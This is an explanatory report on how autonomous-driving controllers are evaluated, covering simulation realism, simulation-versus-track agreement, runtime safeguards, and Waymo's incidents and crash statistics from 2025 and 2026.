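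The recorded human drive lost 19 points and caused a collision in 22% of scenarios, although it had caused none with replayed traffic. This happened because the recording can't respond when the cars around it behave differently from the original ones, just as replayed traffic can't respond to a controller. Neither PLUTO score is therefore a reliable estimate of how PLUTO would do on those streets.

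Simulated vehicles with learned behavior seem to drive more like the recorded people than rule-based vehicles do. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the recorded human drive scored 75.86 with rule-based traffic and 94.25 with learned traffic. On a set of difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed outscored PlanTF 75 to 60 with rule-based traffic but trailed it 67 to 73 with learned traffic. PDM-Closed sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, which the rule-based cars also follow, so it may have had an advantage among them. Results from only one kind of traffic could therefore reflect how well the controller matches the simulator.

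### Road users missing from the recording

A recording made from a car contains only the road users that the car's sensors detected. Suppose a van waiting to turn from the opposite side hides a motorcycle, and the human driver waits. In the simulation, the controller turns across the motorcycle's path without a collision, because the simulator has no motorcycle. Canevaro and colleagues point out that such gaps make a controller look safer than it is whenever it leaves the recorded path. Making the traffic reactive doesn't help, because a road user that isn't in the recording can't react.

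Their own scenarios come from drone footage of the junction, filmed from above, which largely avoids the problem. But a drone recording can make a test too easy. If the simulator gives the controller the position of every road user in the recording, the controller can yield to the motorcycle as though it could see through the van. Testers should keep the motorcycle in the simulation but leave it out of the controller's input until the car's own sensors could have detected it.

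### How realistic the simulated drivers are

The same mistake is possible with simulated human drivers, who may brake for a car that a real driver couldn't have seen. In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each simulated driver information only about the vehicles in its line of sight. They trained the model on recordings from one American intersection and tested it at a second.

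They compared simulated and real encounters on five characteristics. Three of these were how long drivers spent adjusting their speed, how close they were to a collision at the end of the encounter, and how fast they were approaching each other at that point. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real distributions for these three. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less.

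| Model and where it trained | Adjustment time | Final time to collision | Final closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, test intersection | 0.254 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| New model, other intersection only | 0.313 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| New model, other intersection, then briefly at the test one | 0.298 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| SMART, test intersection | 0.423 | 0.057 | 0.214 |

The new model was still more realistic than SMART after the move, even though SMART had trained at the test intersection. However, the new model's error in final closing speed was more than four times as large as when it had trained there too. Simulated drivers also have a generalisation gap, and a controller's test at an unseen intersection may combine that gap with the controller's own.

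The comparison with SMART also favours the new model, because the new model's training rewarded the same kinds of characteristics that the test measured and SMART had a placeholder instead of a proper map. A more robust finding is that when both models trained at the test intersection, their paths were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.57 and 0.59 metres, but their encounters differed considerably. This is possible because a simulated driver can follow nearly the right path and still reach the conflict point at the wrong speed.

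The best-known general test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains, a simulator generates 32 possible futures for each recorded scene, and the score depends on how probable the real future is, judging by those 32. The scale is easy to misread because even vehicles that kept a constant speed scored 0.40 in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), where the paper's own model scored 0.71. That model trailed the leading ones mainly on collisions and leaving the road.

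A higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour in dangerous moments. In a comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, the model with the highest realism score (0.755) collided more often than their own self-play drivers (0.725). The score covers only selected road users in each scene and averages over many features of ordinary driving.

Recordings can't show how an oncoming driver would have reacted if a driverless car had moved differently, and even a perfect score wouldn't change that. Hu and colleagues haven't yet tested an automated vehicle among their simulated drivers, and Li and colleagues state that they haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

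### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

A more direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, with the real car at a test site in California. A car running Apollo turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, stopped halfway and continued. The pedestrian on the track was a dummy on a motorised platform.

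They first simulated 1,294 versions in a detailed copy of the site. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

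The simulator and the track agreed in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases (62.5%) and 14 of 15 runs of the safe ones (93.3%). One of the unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. Simulation was useful for choosing what to test, since picking versions at random would probably have produced far fewer unsafe runs.

The 93.3% is much weaker evidence that a safe result in simulation means safety on the road. About 98% of the simulated versions were safe. If 1% of those and five-eighths of the unsafe ones were unsafe on the track, the cases that were safe in simulation would still account for nearly half of all unsafe cases on the track. Five runs of clearly safe cases are far too few to rule out a 1% rate. In the one case that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the minimum distance fell from 5.85 metres to 1.94 metres.

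Some of the disagreement between the simulated and real runs came from timing. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timing. The simulated and real paths still differed by about 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average, several times the difference between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope properly.

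Matching results can also have different causes. In one track run of an unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same case, it detected the pedestrian but alternated between yielding and going ahead. A developer who fixed only the fault that appeared in simulation might miss the other one.

Agreement between two simulators is a poor substitute for a track test. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple simulator with a more detailed one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for another driving system, FrenetiX, but mostly because both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is less than a tenth of the scenarios where at least one did.

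Few studies publish agreement rates of this kind. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the difference between simulation and reality and found that 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They cite *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compares a small physical car with its virtual copy, as evidence that failures may carry over only partially. They also ask researchers to publish all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and reality, and to separate routine scenarios from those near the pass mark. A single agreement rate can be high just because most scenarios are easy.

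### Measuring the simulator's error

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a simulator's failure rate is close enough to the real one, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Testers choose a tolerance *ε* and an accepted chance of error *α*. The simulator passes if its estimate and the road estimate differ by less than *ε* with a probability above 1 − *α*. If *θ* is the true failure rate and *θ̂* the estimate, the difference has three parts:

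*θ̂*<sub>sim</sub> − *θ̂*<sub>road</sub> = (*θ̂*<sub>sim</sub> − *θ*<sub>sim</sub>) + (*θ*<sub>sim</sub> − *θ*<sub>road</sub>) + (*θ*<sub>road</sub> − *θ̂*<sub>road</sub>)

The first part is the sampling error of the simulated tests, which shrinks with more simulation. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce. The last part is the sampling error of the road tests, and more driving reduces it.

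In their invented example, the failure of interest is a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%), a difference of 1.15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the probability that the estimates are close enough comes to about 0.83. The testers require 0.95, so the simulator fails.

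The testers then double the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and get 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 0.91, still not enough to pass. Most of that rise comes from the new near-miss rate of 2.55%, which happens to be closer to the road's. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have reached only 0.84, or 0.85 with an unlimited number of runs. The testers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and narrowly pass.

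Even after the simulator passes, its later results are less precise than they look. In the example, 50,000 further runs give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%, but that interval is only for the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5%.

A tolerance of two percentage points may be reasonable when the near-miss rate is 3.4%, but if the real rate were 1%, a simulator with no near misses would be within the tolerance. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in a safety case. They would also like a version of the test that is stricter about missed hazards than about false alarms, since the current one treats them equally.

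Testers can improve their estimate of the near-miss rate on the road by simulating the same scenarios they tested there. Suppose 12 of the 500 road scenarios (2.4%) produce a near miss in the improved simulator, compared with 2.83% of the 50,000 simulated runs. The road sample was then probably a little easier than average, and the testers can add the difference to the 3.4% measured on the road, which gives about 3.8%. If the simulator underestimates the near-miss rate by the same amount in both sets, the error cancels out. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val that uses paired results in a similar way.

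None of this works when failures are very rare. At Oregon's average rate of about one crash per two million crossings, a sample of 500 road scenarios has a 99.98% chance of containing no crash. A simulator in which crashes never happen would match a crash-free sample perfectly, and one with ten times too many crashes would nearly always match it too. With no failures, the standard error formula also gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that testers know the rate exactly.

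Near misses are frequent enough to compare, but a simulator can reproduce them accurately and still be wrong about crashes, for example if its simulated drivers keep realistic distances but always brake in time at the last moment. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the case for a simulator must also include evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it. They suggest combining that evidence with the test results in a Bayesian calculation but leave the method for future work.

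## Safeguards for scenarios the controller cannot handle

Developers can't test every scenario, and a simulator can't confirm a very low crash rate before the cars drive on real streets, so developers add safeguards that work while the car is driving. Software can detect an unfamiliar input, block a dangerous manoeuvre, hand over to a simpler controller, stop the car or ask a person for help. Most of these safeguards make the car wait, which is usually harmless for one car but can be dangerous when hundreds wait at once.

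### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each observation by how much it differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the car slows down or another safeguard takes over. Developers can control the rate of false alarms by measuring how often familiar scenes pass the threshold. They can't control the rate of missed dangers the same way, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar scenes. If a detector flags 480 of 500 deliberately strange scenes, the 96% detection rate applies only to those kinds of strangeness.

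False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it checks ten inputs a second and wrongly flags one familiar input in 10,000, a car would have a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real dangers.

A detector for unusual inputs also fails when the input looks familiar but the right action has changed. If it used only camera images, it might not flag the printed wall in Fail2Drive. Even a correct alarm is of little use halfway through a left turn unless the car has a safe action available.

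### Checking each manoeuvre

A safety layer checks the controller's options before the car acts on them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) describes one from the Technical University of Munich. The learned controller normally chooses every 0.4 seconds from up to 63 combinations of lane, direction at the next junction and acceleration.

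For each option, the layer plans the car's path for the next 0.4 seconds and adds an emergency manoeuvre, in which the car either brakes as hard as it can until it stops or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes. The layer keeps the option only if the whole path stays a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and stays out of any place where another vehicle's route crosses it, from the earliest moment that vehicle could arrive. If no option passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from its previous choice, which the layer has already checked. A car that starts with a safe way out therefore always has one, as long as the assumptions hold.

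The researchers trained and tested controllers on recorded traffic from three junctions in Aachen, Germany. These are the ranges across the three junctions on the test scenarios:

| Checks in use | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
| Following distance and lane changes | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Junction crossing | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both | 25–30% | 0% |

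With both checks, the car caused no collisions in roughly 1,450 test scenarios. This count excludes collisions that other vehicles caused, for example by driving into the car from behind. The tradeoff was that the car failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of the scenarios.

Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious settings. The layer assumes that any vehicle may accelerate at up to 8 m/s². If a turning car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, an oncoming car travelling at 30 mph will cover 54 metres in that time at a steady speed, but 118 metres if it accelerates at 8 m/s² throughout. Hardly any driver accelerates that hard, but a guarantee based on this limit has to allow for it.

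The guarantee also depends on conditions that a busy junction can easily violate:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the left turn |
|---|---|
| The car itself can brake and accelerate at 8 m/s² | The road is wet, or the car can't reach 60 mph in 3.4 seconds |
| The car has the exact position and speed of every vehicle nearby | A van hides a motorcycle |
| All other road users are motor vehicles | Someone is on the crosswalk |
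| Other drivers obey the traffic rules | An oncoming car runs a red light |
| The car starts in a safe state | A vehicle suddenly pulls out of a driveway |

The researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and discarded scenarios that began in an unsafe state. They also excluded a fourth, more complex junction, where the car had no information about signs and traffic lights, mostly stopped, and could not reach its goal. The result is good evidence that the check works under its assumptions, but it gives no assurance about the pedestrian in the running example.

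### A simpler controller in reserve

Another design runs a simple controller alongside the learned one as a backup. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) applies it to an unprotected left turn with one oncoming car. The learned controller adjusts the throttle to pass behind or in front of that car. Rules compare the two vehicles' positions and speeds with the point where their paths cross. If the rules predict a collision that cannot otherwise be avoided, a conventional controller brakes. Training penalises the learned controller whenever the backup brakes, so it learns to need the backup less often.

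The design is also meant to cover completely unfamiliar situations, but the switch responds to a predicted collision, not to unfamiliarity. It can help only if the danger is evident from the positions and speeds it receives. Braking may also come too late, or leave the car stopped across the oncoming lane.

A backup adds much less protection when it shares inputs with the main controller. Suppose the learned controller chooses a dangerous action in one turn in 1,000, and the backup fails to correct it in one case in 100. If those failures are independent, one turn in 100,000 ends in a crash. But if both controllers use the same perception software, and that software misses a road user and causes a crash in one turn in 10,000, the total rises to about 11 in 100,000, and improving the backup would hardly reduce it.

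A backup that has to drive, rather than only brake, must also drive well. Hand-written rules don't guarantee this, as PDM-Closed's collisions in the new cities showed.

### Stopping and asking for help

If the car can't continue safely, it can try to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the side of the road. A fault, a failed check or the end of the operational design domain can trigger this. Stopping removes the car's own speed from any later crash, but the car may still be in a dangerous place. Stopping before the junction is usually safe, but a car that stops halfway through its left turn blocks the oncoming lanes. Pulling over is often better than braking in the lane, but it requires the car to detect a free space and steer into it, possibly with the same software that has just failed.

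A stationary car can request help from a remote person. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a Waymo team that responds to requests from the company's cars. Remote help can resolve a situation that is ambiguous to the software, such as whether to enter a junction with broken lights. It is too slow to prevent a crash that is one second away, and it requires a working connection, an adequate view of the scene and an available person.

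### Traffic signals have a stronger safeguard

Signal cabinets usually contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits. Engineers give it a list of which greens may be on together. If conflicting greens stay lit for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor overrides the controller and flashes the lamps, often red in every direction, which drivers treat as an all-way stop. It does this whether a timetable or a neural network requested the greens. To work, the monitor needs a correct list, correct wiring and working electronics.

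Blocking forbidden signal combinations is easier to guarantee than safe driving because the list of combinations is short and the monitor doesn't have to predict what people will do. A learned signal controller that generalises badly to new traffic demand therefore usually causes delays.

The monitor still allows the greens for an unprotected left turn, which are legal but can be dangerous. It also can't check whether the time between conflicting greens is long enough for a particular junction. A cyclist who enters at 5 m/s just as the light turns red needs five seconds to cross 25 metres. If every direction stays red for only two seconds, cross traffic gets a green while the cyclist still has 15 metres to go. Engineers normally fix these intervals outside the learned part of the controller, but more frequent phase changes create more occasions when a cyclist can be caught partway across.

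Long waits can be dangerous too. A controller that minimises vehicle delay may keep pedestrians waiting, and some will eventually cross on red. Queues can also extend into the previous junction and hold up ambulances.

When traffic signals flash or go dark, drivers have to work out who has the right of way. Human drivers each do this on their own, but a robotaxi fleet may send all its difficult cases to the same small group of people.

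### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote person to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

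More detail came out through the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company withheld its figures on stoppages then, but three weeks later it disclosed in a filing with the commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026). They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

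KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
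|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
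| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The backlog can't explain everything, since the obstruction at the substation came more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Suspending the service also didn't clear the streets quickly, because the cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot.

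The city found 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the count is far too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

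The staff shortage affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, probably mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. KQED reports that a state law required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

### Why a test with one car would have missed it

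Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The numbers mostly support this, because even if each of the 1,593 long stops had happened at a different dark signal, the cars would still have crossed about three-quarters of the 7,000 dark signals without a long stop. A single car tested on a track with the traffic lights off would probably have passed, because a remote assistant would have answered it immediately.

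Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes half a minute, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour on average, about 50 arrive each minute. As long as the cars send requests independently, the number will hardly ever exceed 80, so the team seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

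During a power cut, requests for help are no longer independent. If 700 cars reach dark signals and request help within the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, and it may need help again a few blocks later. The stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which can cause more requests. Multiplying one car's average request rate by the size of the fleet would therefore badly underestimate the staff required.

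Stopped cars can also trap each other. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This should reduce the number of requests, though it means relying more on the car's own decisions at dark junctions. Given the 7,000 crossings, that seems a reasonable trade-off, but marking regions this way helps only with power cuts.

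### July gridlock and November floods

On 4 July 2026, fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge drew large crowds, and dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterwards. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, but it isn't clear how much this affected the cars. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

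Loss of communication is a particularly awkward failure because the emergency that causes it can also be the reason a car needs help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car therefore needs a way to get off the road without remote help.

The floods of 18 November 2026 caused similar trouble even though Waymo had prepared for them. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* notes that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service around 11 am. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that by then a car had stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere described a 90-minute trip in which the car pulled over more than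 ten times and the support line became unreachable.

Stopping before deep water is sensible for one car, and driving on could have been much worse. The harm came from where the car stopped and how long it stayed there. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing service keeps cars out of conditions they handle badly, but it depends on a forecast, which isn't available for events such as substation fires and earthquakes.

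A test that counts only collisions would record nearly all of these stops as successes, including the one that delayed the ambulance. SFMTA wants operators to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Developers could also simulate several hundred cars in one district with a limited number of remote assistants, then switch off the traffic signals and later the phone network. They should report how long the cars block each lane and how much time emergency vehicles lose.

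## What driving on public roads adds to the evidence

Developers cannot fully choose in advance which scenarios their cars will meet on public roads. A company decides where its cars operate and when to withdraw them, as Waymo did in the floods, but it cannot control who runs a red light in front of them. Each kind of scenario also occurs at its real frequency, so researchers can calculate a crash rate without a simulator or sampling weights. They still need a fair comparison with human drivers, and the rate partly reflects software that the company has since replaced.

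### The crash record

The longest published record is Waymo's safety data hub, which covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury and 82% fewer with any reported injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) mentions that the company has since put the first figure at 95%.

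These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With a motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the overall reduction in injury crashes. Chance can't explain a difference this large, since with 13 crashes the true reduction could plausibly be between about 93% and 98%. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* cites a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million miles that found the same 96% reduction.

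This is much better evidence about busy junctions than any simulation result so far, but it doesn't separate unprotected left turns from other driving. The hub doesn't report how many left turns the cars made or how many crashes happened during them. If the route-planning software avoids difficult left turns, passengers are safer, but the record contains less evidence about how well the cars make those turns.

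### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Some districts are much more dangerous than others, so Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rates by where its cars drive. If a fifth of the cars' miles in a city are downtown, the downtown crash rate gets a fifth of the weight in the benchmark, even if only a twentieth of local people's driving happens there.

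The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than private cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage. The benchmark overstates Waymo's advantage if robotaxis do a smaller share of their driving at those hours.

How to account for under-reporting is also disputed. Many human drivers never report a crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal regulator. The hub's human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.91 per million miles, based on the assumption that police records miss 32% of cases. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.66, and Waymo's rate of 0.71 would still be about 73% lower. The figures for serious injuries are not corrected for under-reporting, which if anything favours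 the human drivers.

The hub includes crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026). This avoids the problem with Gigaflow's collisions, where the developers assigned the blame themselves. For example, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The six pedestrian crashes in the table presumably include this one, whether or not a careful human could have stopped in time.

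However, the hub includes only crashes in which the Waymo car itself made contact, to match police records. If a robotaxi stops halfway through a left turn and two other cars collide while steering around it, that crash isn't counted. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they rarely stop in the middle of a junction, as a robotaxi may do while it waits for remote help.

The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right benchmark for judging whether Waymo's cars have reduced crashes in these cities, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in a modern car.

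Fatal crashes are too rare to judge separately. At the national average of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about two deaths over this distance, and chance could easily produce anything from none to five. The 94% reduction covers deaths and serious injuries combined, and means about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had fifty.

### An independent check

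Waymo's own researchers developed most of this method. Scientific journals have reviewed their papers, and the company publishes its list of crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. It sometimes changes its methods and records the changes in release notes (Waymo, 2025), so percentages from different years are not strictly comparable.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) is an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It covers 736 crashes from 2021–2024 that happened on public roads while an automated system was driving. The researchers judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers.

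The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The results for all reportable crashes varied much more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The advantage seems well supported for crashes with injuries and less certain for minor crashes.

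Even this study isn't fully independent, because it relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so their crash records are nearly impossible to interpret. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. The human rate in the study works out to about four crashes per million miles. Cruise's cars would have crashed slightly more often than people if they had driven 10 million miles in that period, but half as often if they had driven 25 million. Waymo's good record doesn't show how safe the other companies' cars are, because they use different hardware and software.

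### The school buses

When an American school bus stops with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, other drivers generally have to stop and wait, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too early. The company knows of no collisions that resulted, so the problem does not appear in the crash statistics.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off. The software included a feature to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. The feature had been harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could move off.

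| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release on most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a school bus in Austin |
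| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles |

NHTSA's investigation began with a news report from Atlanta. According to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo car approached from a side street, stopped, and drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, close to children getting off. The agency noted that the system was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that other such incidents were likely.

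Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for illegally passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles, slightly more often than its cars are in an injury crash. The rate per mile doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met a stopped school bus. If they met 1,000 in those weeks (an invented number), 12 illegal passes would be a failure rate of 1.2%. Meeting a stopped school bus is a real example of the rare class with a high failure rate in the earlier left-turn calculation.

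When Waymo announced the recall, it said the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

The January incident shows how a fix can work on the known cases and still not solve the problem. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

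Replaying the autumn incidents with the new software would probably not have revealed this problem. The car did stop, and the wrong answer came from a remote assistant, who would not be part of an ordinary replay. A test would have to include the assistant, with a realistic view of the scene and a realistic rate of mistakes.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Waymo's safety board also considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison is fair, but unlike one person's bad habit, a software fault affects every car with the same release.

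### What the new query does and doesn't establish

NHTSA opened the November query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Bot Mutiny examined the filing and reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the agency's total is confidential.

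This proves that the problem continued, but not that the fix had no effect. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 18 in the next 24 school weeks. Most incidents would have followed the fix, even though the weekly rate had halved. To judge the fix, the agency needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. It also needs to know why the later incidents happened, since a remote assistant's mistake and a software fault need different remedies.

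Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records the illegal pass. The number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses would be more informative.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

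Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident that week, a car appeared to try to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

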